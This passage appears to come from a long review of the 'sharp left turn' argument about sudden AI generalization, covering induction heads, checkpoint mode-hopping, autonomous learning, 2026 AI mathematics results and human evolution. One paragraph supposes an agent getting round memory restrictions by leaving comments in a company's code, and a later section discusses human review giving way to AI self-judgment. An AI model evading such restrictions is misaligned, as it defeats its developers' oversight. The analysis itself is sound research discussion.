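### When networks learn how to learn from examples

Grokking fits the reviewer's account better than the DeepMind version, because a rule for modular addition is useless for anything else. The evidence for the DeepMind version comes from in-context learning, in which a model learns from its input without any change to its weights. For example, a model given a few invented words and their translations may use the words correctly in the next sentence.

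Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied more than thirty transformers and identified a component that does a simple form of this. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the word "Mrs" appears again, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely. It works even for names that never appeared in training, because it copies from the current text.

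An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer of the network, which labels each word with the word before it. Neither head can do this job alone, much as neither weight in the earlier example could produce the output alone.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicted the 500th token of a text with how well it predicted the 50th. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Most of the improvement came in a short period early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Ordinary one-layer transformers did not show the change, because an induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues tested the effect of removing the heads in small models, but their evidence for large models was mostly that the heads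 formed at the same time as in-context learning improved.

The formation of induction heads is a better precedent for the sharp left turn than grokking, because it happened in models trained on ordinary text and was useful for almost any subject. In larger models, some induction heads also matched words by meaning instead of spelling, for instance between a sentence and its translation. But copying what followed an earlier match is much simpler than designing a rocket, and the heads formed near the start of training, when the models could do very little.

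Other experiments measure how varied the training must be before a network stops memorizing tasks and learns a procedure for solving them. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made a very large number of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pictures in a particular way and shuffled the labels, so that a 7 might become a pattern of grey dots with the label 3. The transformer saw some labelled examples from a task and had to label the next picture.

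A transformer trained on few tasks memorized them. With enough tasks, roughly ten thousand, a large enough transformer learned to work out the labels from the examples, so it could do tasks it had never seen. It could even learn to classify pictures of clothing to some extent, although all its training pictures came from handwritten digits.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a similar threshold in a problem simple enough that a transformer's answers could be compared with the mathematically best ones. Each task was a hidden formula that multiplied eight numbers by eight fixed weights, summed the results and added random noise. The transformer saw up to 16 examples and had to predict the outputs.

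A transformer trained on few formulas behaved as if the answer had to be one of them, which is a poor assumption for a new formula. Above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ formulas (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), it behaved much like ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the weights from the examples without assuming they match a training formula. Ridge regression is slightly worse for the training formulas because it ignores their limited number, so the transformer generalized because it did not find the best possible solution to its training problem.

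The threshold came from comparing transformers that were each trained on a different number of formulas, so it doesn't show that a single network would suddenly improve during training. It does suggest that a developer who adds more kinds of tasks to the training data may at some point get a system that can do the whole family of tasks.

The size of that family is the main limit on all these results. Raventós and colleagues used only formulas that multiply and add, and learning to fit those does not teach a transformer to fit curves, let alone to do biology. A critic can reasonably say that every network in these experiments learned a method about as broad as its training, and that the sharp left turn requires a much broader one.

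A defender can answer that large language models are trained on very broad data. If a network trained on one family of formulas learns a method for that family, a network trained on much of what people have written might learn a method for whatever people write about, including science. This extrapolation is reasonable, but it assumes that the subjects people write about share structure in the way the formulas do. A critic who thinks they share little would expect a language model to learn thousands of narrow procedures from the same data.

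### Whether large language models switch in the same way

The loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly, with no obvious moment at which separate skills merge, but averaging may hide the changes. If a model has 10,000 separate skills and one of them suddenly improves, the average may move by only a ten-thousandth of that improvement. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, from 2024, gives evidence of this, reporting that the total loss decreased smoothly while the loss on individual pieces of text had sudden drops and rises.

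A defender can say this finding shows that a smooth curve does not rule out abrupt changes underneath. A critic can reply that thousands of small jumps at different times amount to gradual progress. The critic can add that a method shared by many skills would improve them all together, so its effect should not average out. Induction heads did produce a visible bump in the loss for this reason.

The defender's best answer is that the loss gives equal weight to every token, and most tokens need little thought. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that three simple quantities account for up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that language models give to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the surrounding text. A much better method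 of reasoning might therefore change the probabilities of only a few words, such as the one that decides whether a proof is correct, and barely affect the loss. The figure also suggests that these models spend most of their training on patterns that need no general method.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the switch using tests in which a superficial pattern and a real solution give different answers. In one test, the model is given solved arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by 68 − 60. It answers 8 if it does the arithmetic, or the next number in the series if it continues the pattern. Another test labels favourable film reviews as negative and unfavourable ones as positive, to see whether the model follows the examples or the labels' usual meanings.

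Wen and colleagues applied the tests to OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of language models whose developers have published their training data and many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. All the checkpoints came from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The models repeatedly switched between matching patterns and generalizing, which the researchers call mode-hopping. The usual view is that models start by matching patterns and steadily come to generalize. On the test with the sums, the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo3 got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

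In another test, the model read 90 harmless-looking facts about a historical figure, such as the name of his dog, and had to identify him and answer further questions. From 2 trillion tokens of training onwards, it named him correctly about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on the further questions, such as who his doctor was, still varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

The swings do not look like ordinary noise. Scores on ten common sets of questions stayed stable throughout, and even a large additional training step hardly changed the answers. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. The swings also appeared when Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers instead of counting correct ones. The models were not undertrained, since they had read 9 to 90 times as much text as a common rule recommends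 for their size.

Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial circuits compete for limited space in the network, and that the recent training data may decide which dominates. This resembles the collapse that Varma and colleagues produced by reducing the number of examples, except that the large models switched back and forth on randomly shuffled data. This switching supports part of the reviewer's account, in which different solutions coexist and training shifts the balance between them. But in that account the general solution takes over permanently, and here it often gave way again. The reviewer was also describing reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pre-training, and these tests don't show whether the competition continues there.

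On several tests, the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo3 almost never got past the superficial answer, while the larger version often did. Larger models still hopped, but on harder tasks. A defender of the claim can take this as a sign that models will settle on the general solution more reliably as they grow. Companies with the most capable models do not publish their checkpoints, so outsiders cannot check whether those models already do.

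The tests also give some idea of how much the general solutions have in common. If a single core produced them all, a checkpoint that generalized on one test should have generalized on the others, but the correlations were usually low. On the test with reversed labels, results for two collections of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, although both involve telling praise from criticism. Wen and colleagues found a correlation below 0.1 between judging reviews and sorting questions by topic, in the May 2026 version of their work. These models therefore seem to have had many general circuits of limited scope, which appeared and disappeared more or less independently. The correlations were higher in larger models, as one would expect if skills merge with scale, but still far below what a single core would produce.

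The May version also tested whether simpler solutions generalize better, an idea that much of the argument for a general method relies on. Several measures of the complexity of a network's solution had correlations of 0.45 to 0.54 with how well it generalized. But Wen and colleagues picked the best layer of the network for each measure, and a random measure reached 0.4 in the same way, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Checkpoints that generalized well could be simple or complicated. Wen and colleagues end the post sceptical of simplicity as a guide to generalization and of any simple phase-transition model of training, in which there is a single abrupt change from one state to another.

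Its view of generalization itself is more favourable, suggesting that a well-trained model tends to use the general solution even when a shortcut is available. Developers may also be able to encourage this. In a small trial, Wen and colleagues selected training data from periods in which OLMo3 had moved towards doing the sums properly, and further training on those data kept the model in that mode. They also compared a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens, which had done well across their tests, with one from 4.9 trillion, which had done badly. After the same additional training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions and the later one 29.8%. The hopping in these models may therefore not last, since a company could choose checkpoints and data that favour generalization.

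## Learning on the job as a route beyond the training data

An AI system could keep learning from its work after its main training ends, as most people learn a job mainly by doing it. Lasting improvement of this kind is called continual learning. It could extend a system's abilities to fields its training never covered, even if training gave it little more than a good way to learn.

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind think capabilities will generalize far if a system learns and reasons outside the process that trained it. They compare this to human culture, which changes outside genetic evolution and much faster than genes do.

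### Ways to learn without gradient descent

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its software. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, perhaps thousands of times. The DeepMind researchers' suggestions might then look like this:

- The agent writes notes to itself. After each repair it records the cause of the fault in a file, and it reads the file before the next repair. A year later the file contains a great deal that no training example did, although the weights have not changed.
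- The agent searches over prompts, the instructions a language model receives. It tries fifty versions of its own instructions on old faults and keeps the version that repairs the most. This is a kind of training, but the agent carries it out itself and changes words instead of weights.
- The agent's memory grows past a critical point. Notes on a thousand separate faults may eventually be enough to work out how the whole system fits together, which no single note would have shown.
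- The agent gets more thinking done. An explanation of how to work through some type of problem step by step might let the model do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power that used to give it a day's worth.

Developers worried about an agent's growing memory could restrict it, but the restriction may not fully work. An agent without a notes file can still leave comments in the company's code and read them a month later. Krakovna and her colleagues also list suggestions by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, such as a system that reasons about how to think better, or one that hands parts of its task to subagents that it directs.

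In 2022 these were mostly guesses about future systems, but several have since become real. Epoch AI, a research organization, tests language models on unsolved mathematical problems. Its *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an agent that can work on one problem for 72 hours, using a persistent memory, a to-do list and subagents. Models also now reason for longer. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that one of its models spent about 88 hours developing a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions.

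### What makes knowledge accumulate

An agent's notes help only if they are accurate. If it records the wrong causes of faults, its repairs will get worse every month, and a longer memory will only give it more mistakes to rely on.

Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, published in January 2025, considers what else a system needs. He imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They receive no new data, but they come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in. Byrnes divides this kind of progress into three ingredients:

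1. **Generation.** Someone comes up with new ideas.
2. **Selection.** Someone keeps the good ideas and drops the bad ones.
3. **Open-ended accumulation.** Further ideas build on those that survived, and so on without a limit.

A system that supplied all three by itself would be capable of autonomous learning, and Byrnes thinks it could go arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge. He describes general intelligence as "not knowing how to do something, and then being able to figure it out". He uses "the sharp left turn" to mean the transition to autonomous learning.

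Autonomous learning differs from the way AI companies have improved their models so far. A new language model is usually better than the last because people gave it more layers, more data or a better training method. Like Soares, Byrnes also distinguishes autonomous learning from recursive self-improvement.

Some AI systems already have all three ingredients in a narrow field. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It generated moves, the rules of chess determined who had won, and training stored the lessons in its weights. The rules served as a verifier, an outside check that reliably distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, the verifier can be Lean, a language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. An AI system can produce many attempted proofs, keep those Lean accepts, and train on them.

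Mathematicians built almost all of their subject without any such program. They relied on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. His example is Alexander Grothendieck, who wrote that he felt clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas as if at play. Grothendieck still rebuilt the foundations of a large part of mathematics, which Byrnes, following another writer, credits to his discernment.

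Discernment matters for the sharp left turn because most subjects have no verifier like Lean. No program can certify that a military strategy is sound or that a business plan will work. Good discernment would let a system learn autonomously in any subject, instead of only in those that have a verifier.

The critic Quintin Pope states the requirement differently. He argues that autonomous learning needs a generator-discriminator gap, meaning that the system must be better at recognizing good outputs than at producing them. Many people, for example, can recognize a good tune but could not compose one. A system with this gap can compose a hundred tunes, pick the best, train on them and repeat. Byrnes agrees with this much. Progress would stop once the system composed as well as it could judge, but he points out that its judgment can improve too. People who think about mathematics for years get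 better at seeing which ideas are plausible and important, even without outside feedback.

It is less clear whether training with a verifier produces discernment that works without one. OpenAI apparently trained its o1 model on problems with known answers, hoping it would also learn to reason well about other problems. Byrnes thinks this worked to some extent for new questions in science and mathematics, but had heard that such models got slightly worse at poetry.

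When Byrnes wrote, he thought no publicly available model had the full set of ingredients to any significant degree. He did not deny that models had discernment, since a chatbot can give a decent answer when asked whether an idea is plausible. But their judgments did not accumulate. When scientists discover that a belief is false, the next edition of the textbook leaves it out and the next generation never learns it. A model that spotted its own error in one conversation would start the next with the same weights, and might well repeat the error.

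### How good the judge has to be

A hypothetical example shows why selection matters so much. Suppose a system generates 100 ideas, only 5 of them sound, and a judge decides which to store. The judge could be the system itself, another program or a person. Judge A keeps 90% of the sound ideas and 10% of the unsound ones, while Judge B keeps 99% of the sound ideas and 1% of the unsound ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
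|---|---|---|
| Sound ideas stored, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.95 |
| Unsound ideas stored, out of 95 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Share of the store that is sound | 32% | 84% |
| Chance that two stored ideas are both sound | 10% | 70% |
| Chance that four stored ideas are all sound | 1% | 50% |

Judge A gives the right verdict 90% of the time, but two thirds of the ideas in its store are wrong because so many of the ideas it judged were bad. The problem gets worse when new ideas depend on old ones. If a new idea depends on two ideas from judge A's store, both are right only one time in ten, compared with about seven times in ten for judge B. A system with judge B could accumulate knowledge, while one with judge A would mostly build on mistakes. A fairly small improvement in judgment can therefore determine whether a system learns autonomously or fills its memory with false ideas.

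Almost all of judge B's advantage comes from rejecting unsound ideas. If judge A kept 99% of the sound ideas but still let through 10% of the unsound ones, only 34% of the ideas in its store would be sound. That share would rise to 83% if it kept 90% of the sound ideas and let through 1% of the unsound ones. This is why a verifier such as Lean is so valuable. Lean may reject a correct proof because a detail is missing, but it practically never accepts a wrong one, so everything in the store is safe to build on.

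The example assumes that the judge checks each idea once. If judge A checked its store again and its new mistakes were independent of the old ones, the share of sound ideas would rise from 32% to 81%. But a judge that misunderstood an idea the first time will often misunderstand it in the same way again, and then the second check adds little. This is a reason to want several judges who think differently. Human science has them, but a thousand copies of one model may not provide that variety.

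### Memory and models that train themselves

Work on agent memory and continual learning mostly addresses the third ingredient, accumulation. The simplest method is to save text in files or a database and have the model read the relevant parts later. People can inspect and delete what it has saved, but the saved knowledge helps only when it is in the model's context window, the text the model can take in at one time. Byrnes considers this far more limited than changing the model's weights.

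The alternative is to let a model's weights change as it works. A company could regularly run gradient descent on records of its agent's actions and their results. In experiments, researchers have had language models write training examples based on a new text, then trained the models on those examples. One well-known difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older abilities because both depend on the same weights. Developers can reduce it by mixing old material with the new, but each update then takes more compute.

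Neither method includes a way to select the correct conclusions. A model that trains on its own conclusions needs one, and a mistake is harder to remove from billions of weights than from a file. Better memory would make things worse if a judge like A chose what to keep.

### Open mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best place to look for autonomous learning, because software can check proofs and there are problems that nobody has solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 difficult and important ones that were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five language models did on them. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that passed a check in Lean.

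OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. No proof of either result existed before, so Astra cannot have learned them from its training data. Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total to five problems at a cost of more than $220,000. On two of the five, Astra succeeded in only one attempt out of three. One success was enough because the attempts were checked with Lean, a proof verifier, so nobody had to search for the correct proof among the failures.

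These results show the model generating proofs and Lean selecting the correct ones, but they provide little evidence about accumulation. Bloom chose independent problems, so that solving one would not immediately solve another, and the score does not measure whether working on one problem makes a model better at the next.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger body of work by an unreleased model. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, produced in an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 Erdős problems had solutions, many of them from this release.

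Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own repository, that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. The others depended on ordinary judgment, so they are better evidence about discernment. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, though he thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. If he is right about the unverified ones, the process that produced and selected them was much more reliable than judge A. It is hard to say how much of that reliability came from the model, because outsiders do not know exactly how OpenAI decided what to publish.

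OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. This is a small-scale example of the problem in the table. The model's work accumulated in a modest way, with some papers building on others in the same release, so one mistake led to three withdrawals. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but they came before mathematicians had time to read most of the manuscripts.

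Even when Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the answer matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of OpenAI results. For the Erdős tests, Bloom reviewed the statements that AI had translated into Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution did not correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But readers could not treat Lean's acceptance of the formal proof as evidence that the written one was correct.

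Checking everything in Lean would also be laborious. An OpenAI model's disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points ran to 18 pages, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of the extra length came from proving a known theorem that nobody had added to Lean's standard library. The library is a store of accumulated knowledge, and each theorem that people or machines add makes later proofs shorter.

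Verifying a proof doesn't show whether the question was worth answering. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found only seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Other mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. If they are right, the model was generating questions as well as answers, and choosing good questions takes judgment that Lean can't provide.

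People have also done most of the work of building on results from one project to the next. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its disproof of the conjecture about distances has already inspired further work in both fields. Others are therefore building on an AI result, but they can do so without any model having learned from it.

### Research without a verifier

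AI research is a harder test than mathematics, because an experiment can run without errors and still fail to answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions that human researchers had already worked on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected the results.

These agents clearly had part of the first ingredient, since they could carry out a project from beginning to end. The authors supplied the second by judging the work, and their verdict was unfavourable. If the agents had stored their results and used them as the starting point for further research, they would have been building on work that experts did not accept. Two case studies do not establish how often agents fail in this way, but they fit Byrnes's view that the ability to do the work can exist without the ability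 to judge it.

### Whether feedback from the world sets the pace

One reason to doubt that discernment can achieve so much is that knowledge has to come from somewhere. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems cannot become good at most things without practising them, and that only the real world can provide the practice. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A system that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its own tests without getting much better at anything else.

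Reed thinks the necessary data often do not exist. The internet contains a great deal of computer code, which is what programmers want a model to produce. For most other tasks, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Training a model on books about negotiation is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner would not solve this problem, because it would still have no relevant data.

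Reed thinks simulation would not solve the problem either, because a system can hardly simulate a task well enough to practise it before it understands what success involves. Some facts also don't exist until somebody acts, such as how customers will respond to a product no one has sold. Even in programming, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. If a system stored such solutions, only slightly more than half would be sound, and two picked at random would both be sound little more than a quarter of the time.

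Reed applies the same argument to continual learning. An AI researcher in a data centre might try to invent a perfect method of learning from experience, so that a system could master any field within moments of entering it. Reed doubts that the researcher could tell a good method from a bad one without testing both on a variety of real problems.

Byrnes had already answered a similar argument from Pope, who suggested that an AI might make very fast progress by gathering new data unusually quickly. Byrnes agrees that evidence is necessary, but he compares it to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements because they know which ones to make and what to conclude from them. He says that in neuroscience, his own field, published papers often already contain useful data that nobody has analysed well. The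 number of experiments a system ran would therefore be a poor measure of how much it had discovered.

A sceptic could object that subjects without clear feedback, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made the least progress. Byrnes sees some truth in this but thinks it is much too strong as a general claim. His best counterexample is mathematics, which advanced for thousands of years on discernment alone. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, though, because a mathematician can check an argument by thinking harder, which would not work for a general's battle plan.

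The objection is stronger against a system that learns in isolation than against a deployed system that learns from its work. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible, but he expects it to depend on wide deployment, in which AI systems do real work across the economy and companies collect the results. One reader of Reed's essay argued that companies will start with the industries where deployment is easiest, and that the data from those industries might be enough to produce a sudden gain in generalization like that seen in grokking.

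Reed's argument still applies only to the speed of learning. A system that managed restaurants would have to wait months to find out whether its changes had worked. Thousands of copies could pool their experience and learn far more in those months than any human manager, but they could not get the first results any sooner. Progress would be slowest in fields where consequences take years to appear, and fastest in mathematics and programming, where checking takes minutes or hours.

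### Gradual progress and human supervision

Learning on the job also might not bring abrupt change. In-context learning may get a little better with each model, which would give developers time to notice what their systems can learn and to adapt. One reader asked Soares whether he would change his mind if researchers found that in-context learning improved smoothly with scale.

Smooth improvement in a system's judgment can steeply raise the quality of the ideas it accumulates. Suppose 5% of new ideas are sound and a judge always keeps 90% of those, while the share of unsound ideas it lets through falls from 10% to 5%, then 2%, then 1%. The chance that four stored ideas are all sound rises from 1% to 6%, then 24%, then 46%. Someone who measured the judge at each stage would see no jump and could predict the next stage. But someone who looked only at the finished work might see almost nothing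 worthwhile for a long time and then a great deal. Byrnes expects the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

Many AI optimists expect humans to stay involved at every step. If people judge each new idea before the system builds on it, they can also say what they want done with it. Byrnes agrees that people use language models this way today. In the mathematics of 2026, for example, OpenAI chose what to release, Bloom checked the formal statements, and mathematicians were still deciding which results mattered.

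He doubts that it will last, because people will eventually build systems that can do the judging themselves. OpenAI's release also shows how quickly human review can become the bottleneck. The guide to the manuscripts was about 40 pages long, and the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo said that even reading the summaries was overwhelming. A company whose model produces results faster than anyone can read them will be tempted to let the model decide which are sound.

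Byrnes sees a problem for people who hope AI will do the research needed to keep AI safe. He expects AI to make researchers perhaps 50% more productive as long as humans supply the selection and accumulation. A tenfold gain would require systems that run all three steps by themselves, which are the systems the safety research was supposed to prepare for.

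## What happened in human evolution

Soares relies heavily on humans because they are the only clear example of minds that work well far outside the conditions that shaped them. Besides the Moon landing, he cites how far humans have surpassed other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. A graph of the animal record for any of these, humans included, would stay nearly level for a very long time, then rise steeply once humans had machines.

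Soares expects sceptics to reply that natural selection did not work very intelligently, that humans were not so far above the existing trend, or that humans became powerful by inventing culture, in which case nothing that starts out inside human culture could overtake it in the same way. He doesn't answer these replies in his post. The evidence from brains, tools and animal behaviour on the last two is mixed.

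### A larger primate brain

Humans, chimpanzees and bonobos had a common ancestor about 6 million years ago, according to *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*. The human brain is now about three times the size of a great ape's.

Researchers used to put more weight on brain size relative to body size, because elephants and whales have larger brains than people do. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) questions this measure because capuchin monkeys have much larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, yet gorillas do better on tests of cognition.

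Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) explains that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as large, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent with a brain as heavy as a human's would therefore have about 12 billion neurons. Humans have about 86 billion, the number expected of a primate with a brain that size. The same rule gives 28 billion for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla. She concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with a remarkable number of neurons put together in the ordinary primate way.

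Scaling up the brain may have taken few genetic changes. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the size of the human brain mainly to fast foetal growth that continues into early infancy, which evolution achieved by altering the activity of a few regulators. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* cites experiments on laboratory-grown tissue in which one stage of division in the cells that produce neurons lasts about 17.5 hours in humans and 12.8 in chimpanzees. These findings fit Soares's picture of a small biological change, at least in that evolution seems to have prolonged an existing process, although the resulting threefold increase in neurons is large.

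Herculano-Houzel also predicted that humans would have more neurons than any other animal. But elephants have about 251 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. Only 5.6 billion of those are in the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain, which does much of the planning and reasoning. An explanation based on neuron counts therefore has to be about the cortex. Humans have about 16 billion neurons there, and *The elephant brain in numbers* estimates 8 billion for chimpanzees.

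A twofold difference in neuron number is not very large. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three counts of human cortical neurons, and in each one individuals differed by a factor of two or more. Some of that spread may be measurement error, but if even part of it is real, a difference that also occurs between people can hardly explain by itself why only humans have universities.

Other researchers look for the explanation in the brain's organisation. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* (2005) reports Holloway's view that reorganisation mattered at least as much as growth. Semendeferi et al. (2011), in *Spatial organization of neurons*, found that neurons in the foremost part of the brain are arranged differently in humans and apes, and suggested that human evolution left more room there for connections. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016)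 found that the prefrontal cortex holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates, which counts against an older claim that this region is exceptionally large in humans.

### Three million years of tools

Stone tools survive for millions of years, so they offer a rough record of what human ancestors could do. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, estimated the tools' complexity by counting the steps needed to make them. They ranked 62 ways of making tools from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*. The table puts their results next to Herculano-Houzel's estimates of neuron numbers in extinct species, which are based on skull size. The later dates are approximate and widely accepted.

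| Years ago | Neurons in the brain | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | 27–35 billion (*Australopithecus* and its relatives) | First known stone tools, later ones with 2–4 steps |
| 1.8 million | About 62 billion (*Homo erectus*) | Start of a rise to as many as 7 steps |
| 600,000 | 76–90 billion (*Homo heidelbergensis*, later Neanderthals) | Up to 18 steps |
| 300,000 | About as many as today (first *Homo sapiens*) | Stone blades on handles, hearths |
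| 12,000 | As today | Farming |
| 5,000 | As today | Writing |
| 240 | As today | First balloon flight with people aboard |
| 57 | As today | Moon landing |

The first toolmakers probably had about as many neurons as a chimpanzee, so making simple stone tools did not depend on a larger brain. The tools then stayed very simple for about one and a half million years. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in the African record of the Oldowan, the early technique of striking sharp flakes from a stone, and found none long enough to suggest that people had forgotten the technique. Each generation may have learned it from the last and added almost nothing, or people may have kept reinventing it.

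Paige and Perreault think cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that each generation inherits and improves, had begun by about 600,000 years ago. They argue that tools with so many steps depended on it. People were also building hearths and fixing blades to handles during the same broad period. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) notes that cumulative culture may have begun before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. Stone is a biased sample, however, because a tradition of making nets or digging sticks could have grown steadily for a million years without leaving any trace.

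Brains grew in the same period, so the tools alone do not show whether better brains produced better culture or the reverse. The use of fire suggests that both happened. Each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 86 billion in a human brain use about 516, roughly a quarter of what the body uses. Herculano-Houzel doubts that a great ape could find enough raw food to support so many neurons. Cooking makes far more energy available from the same food, and she thinks it may have made the human brain possible. But people learn from each other how to keep a fire going and cook on it, so a cultural practice may have helped to fuel the brain that later improved the culture.

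This makes it difficult to attribute human success either to a biological change that came first, with culture only a consequence of it, or to cultural change alone, with biology staying the same.

The last 300,000 years are easier to interpret because brain size barely changed. Fossil skulls suggest that the shape of the brain went on changing until somewhere between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so the earliest *Homo sapiens* may have thought a little differently from people today. But people with essentially modern brains lived for more than 20,000 years without farms, and for about 30,000 without writing. The slow accumulation of knowledge can explain this delay, while better individual reasoning cannot explain it on its own, because people already had those brains.

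The curves for airspeed and altitude bent even later. For more than 99.9% of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed, nobody flew. Soares is right that the curves bend sharply, but they do so hundreds of thousands of years after the main growth of the brain, a gap too short to see on a graph covering a billion years.

Children from every human population can learn algebra, including populations whose ancestors separated tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote down a number. This favours Soares, because the capacity to learn algebra must have existed long before anyone used it. Culture explains when people began to do mathematics, but not why their brains were able to. Natural selection cannot have favoured algebra before anyone did it, so the capacity came from brains that evolved for something else.

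### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, they should do better at every sort of problem. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this prediction on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school or learned to read. Everyone did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Ten concerned the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved or choosing the larger of two amounts. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

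| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, and far worse at using the stick. They did better on the social tasks, most of all when they could learn from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these to learn their other skills. Tomasello and Moll (2010) also argue that if humans only had more computing power, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on every task.

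Herrmann and colleagues also mention another interpretation. The children did better than both kinds of ape on the three tasks about causes that required a judgment before acting, such as the one with the noise. The special human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be a general form of reasoning, which is closer to what Soares has in mind.

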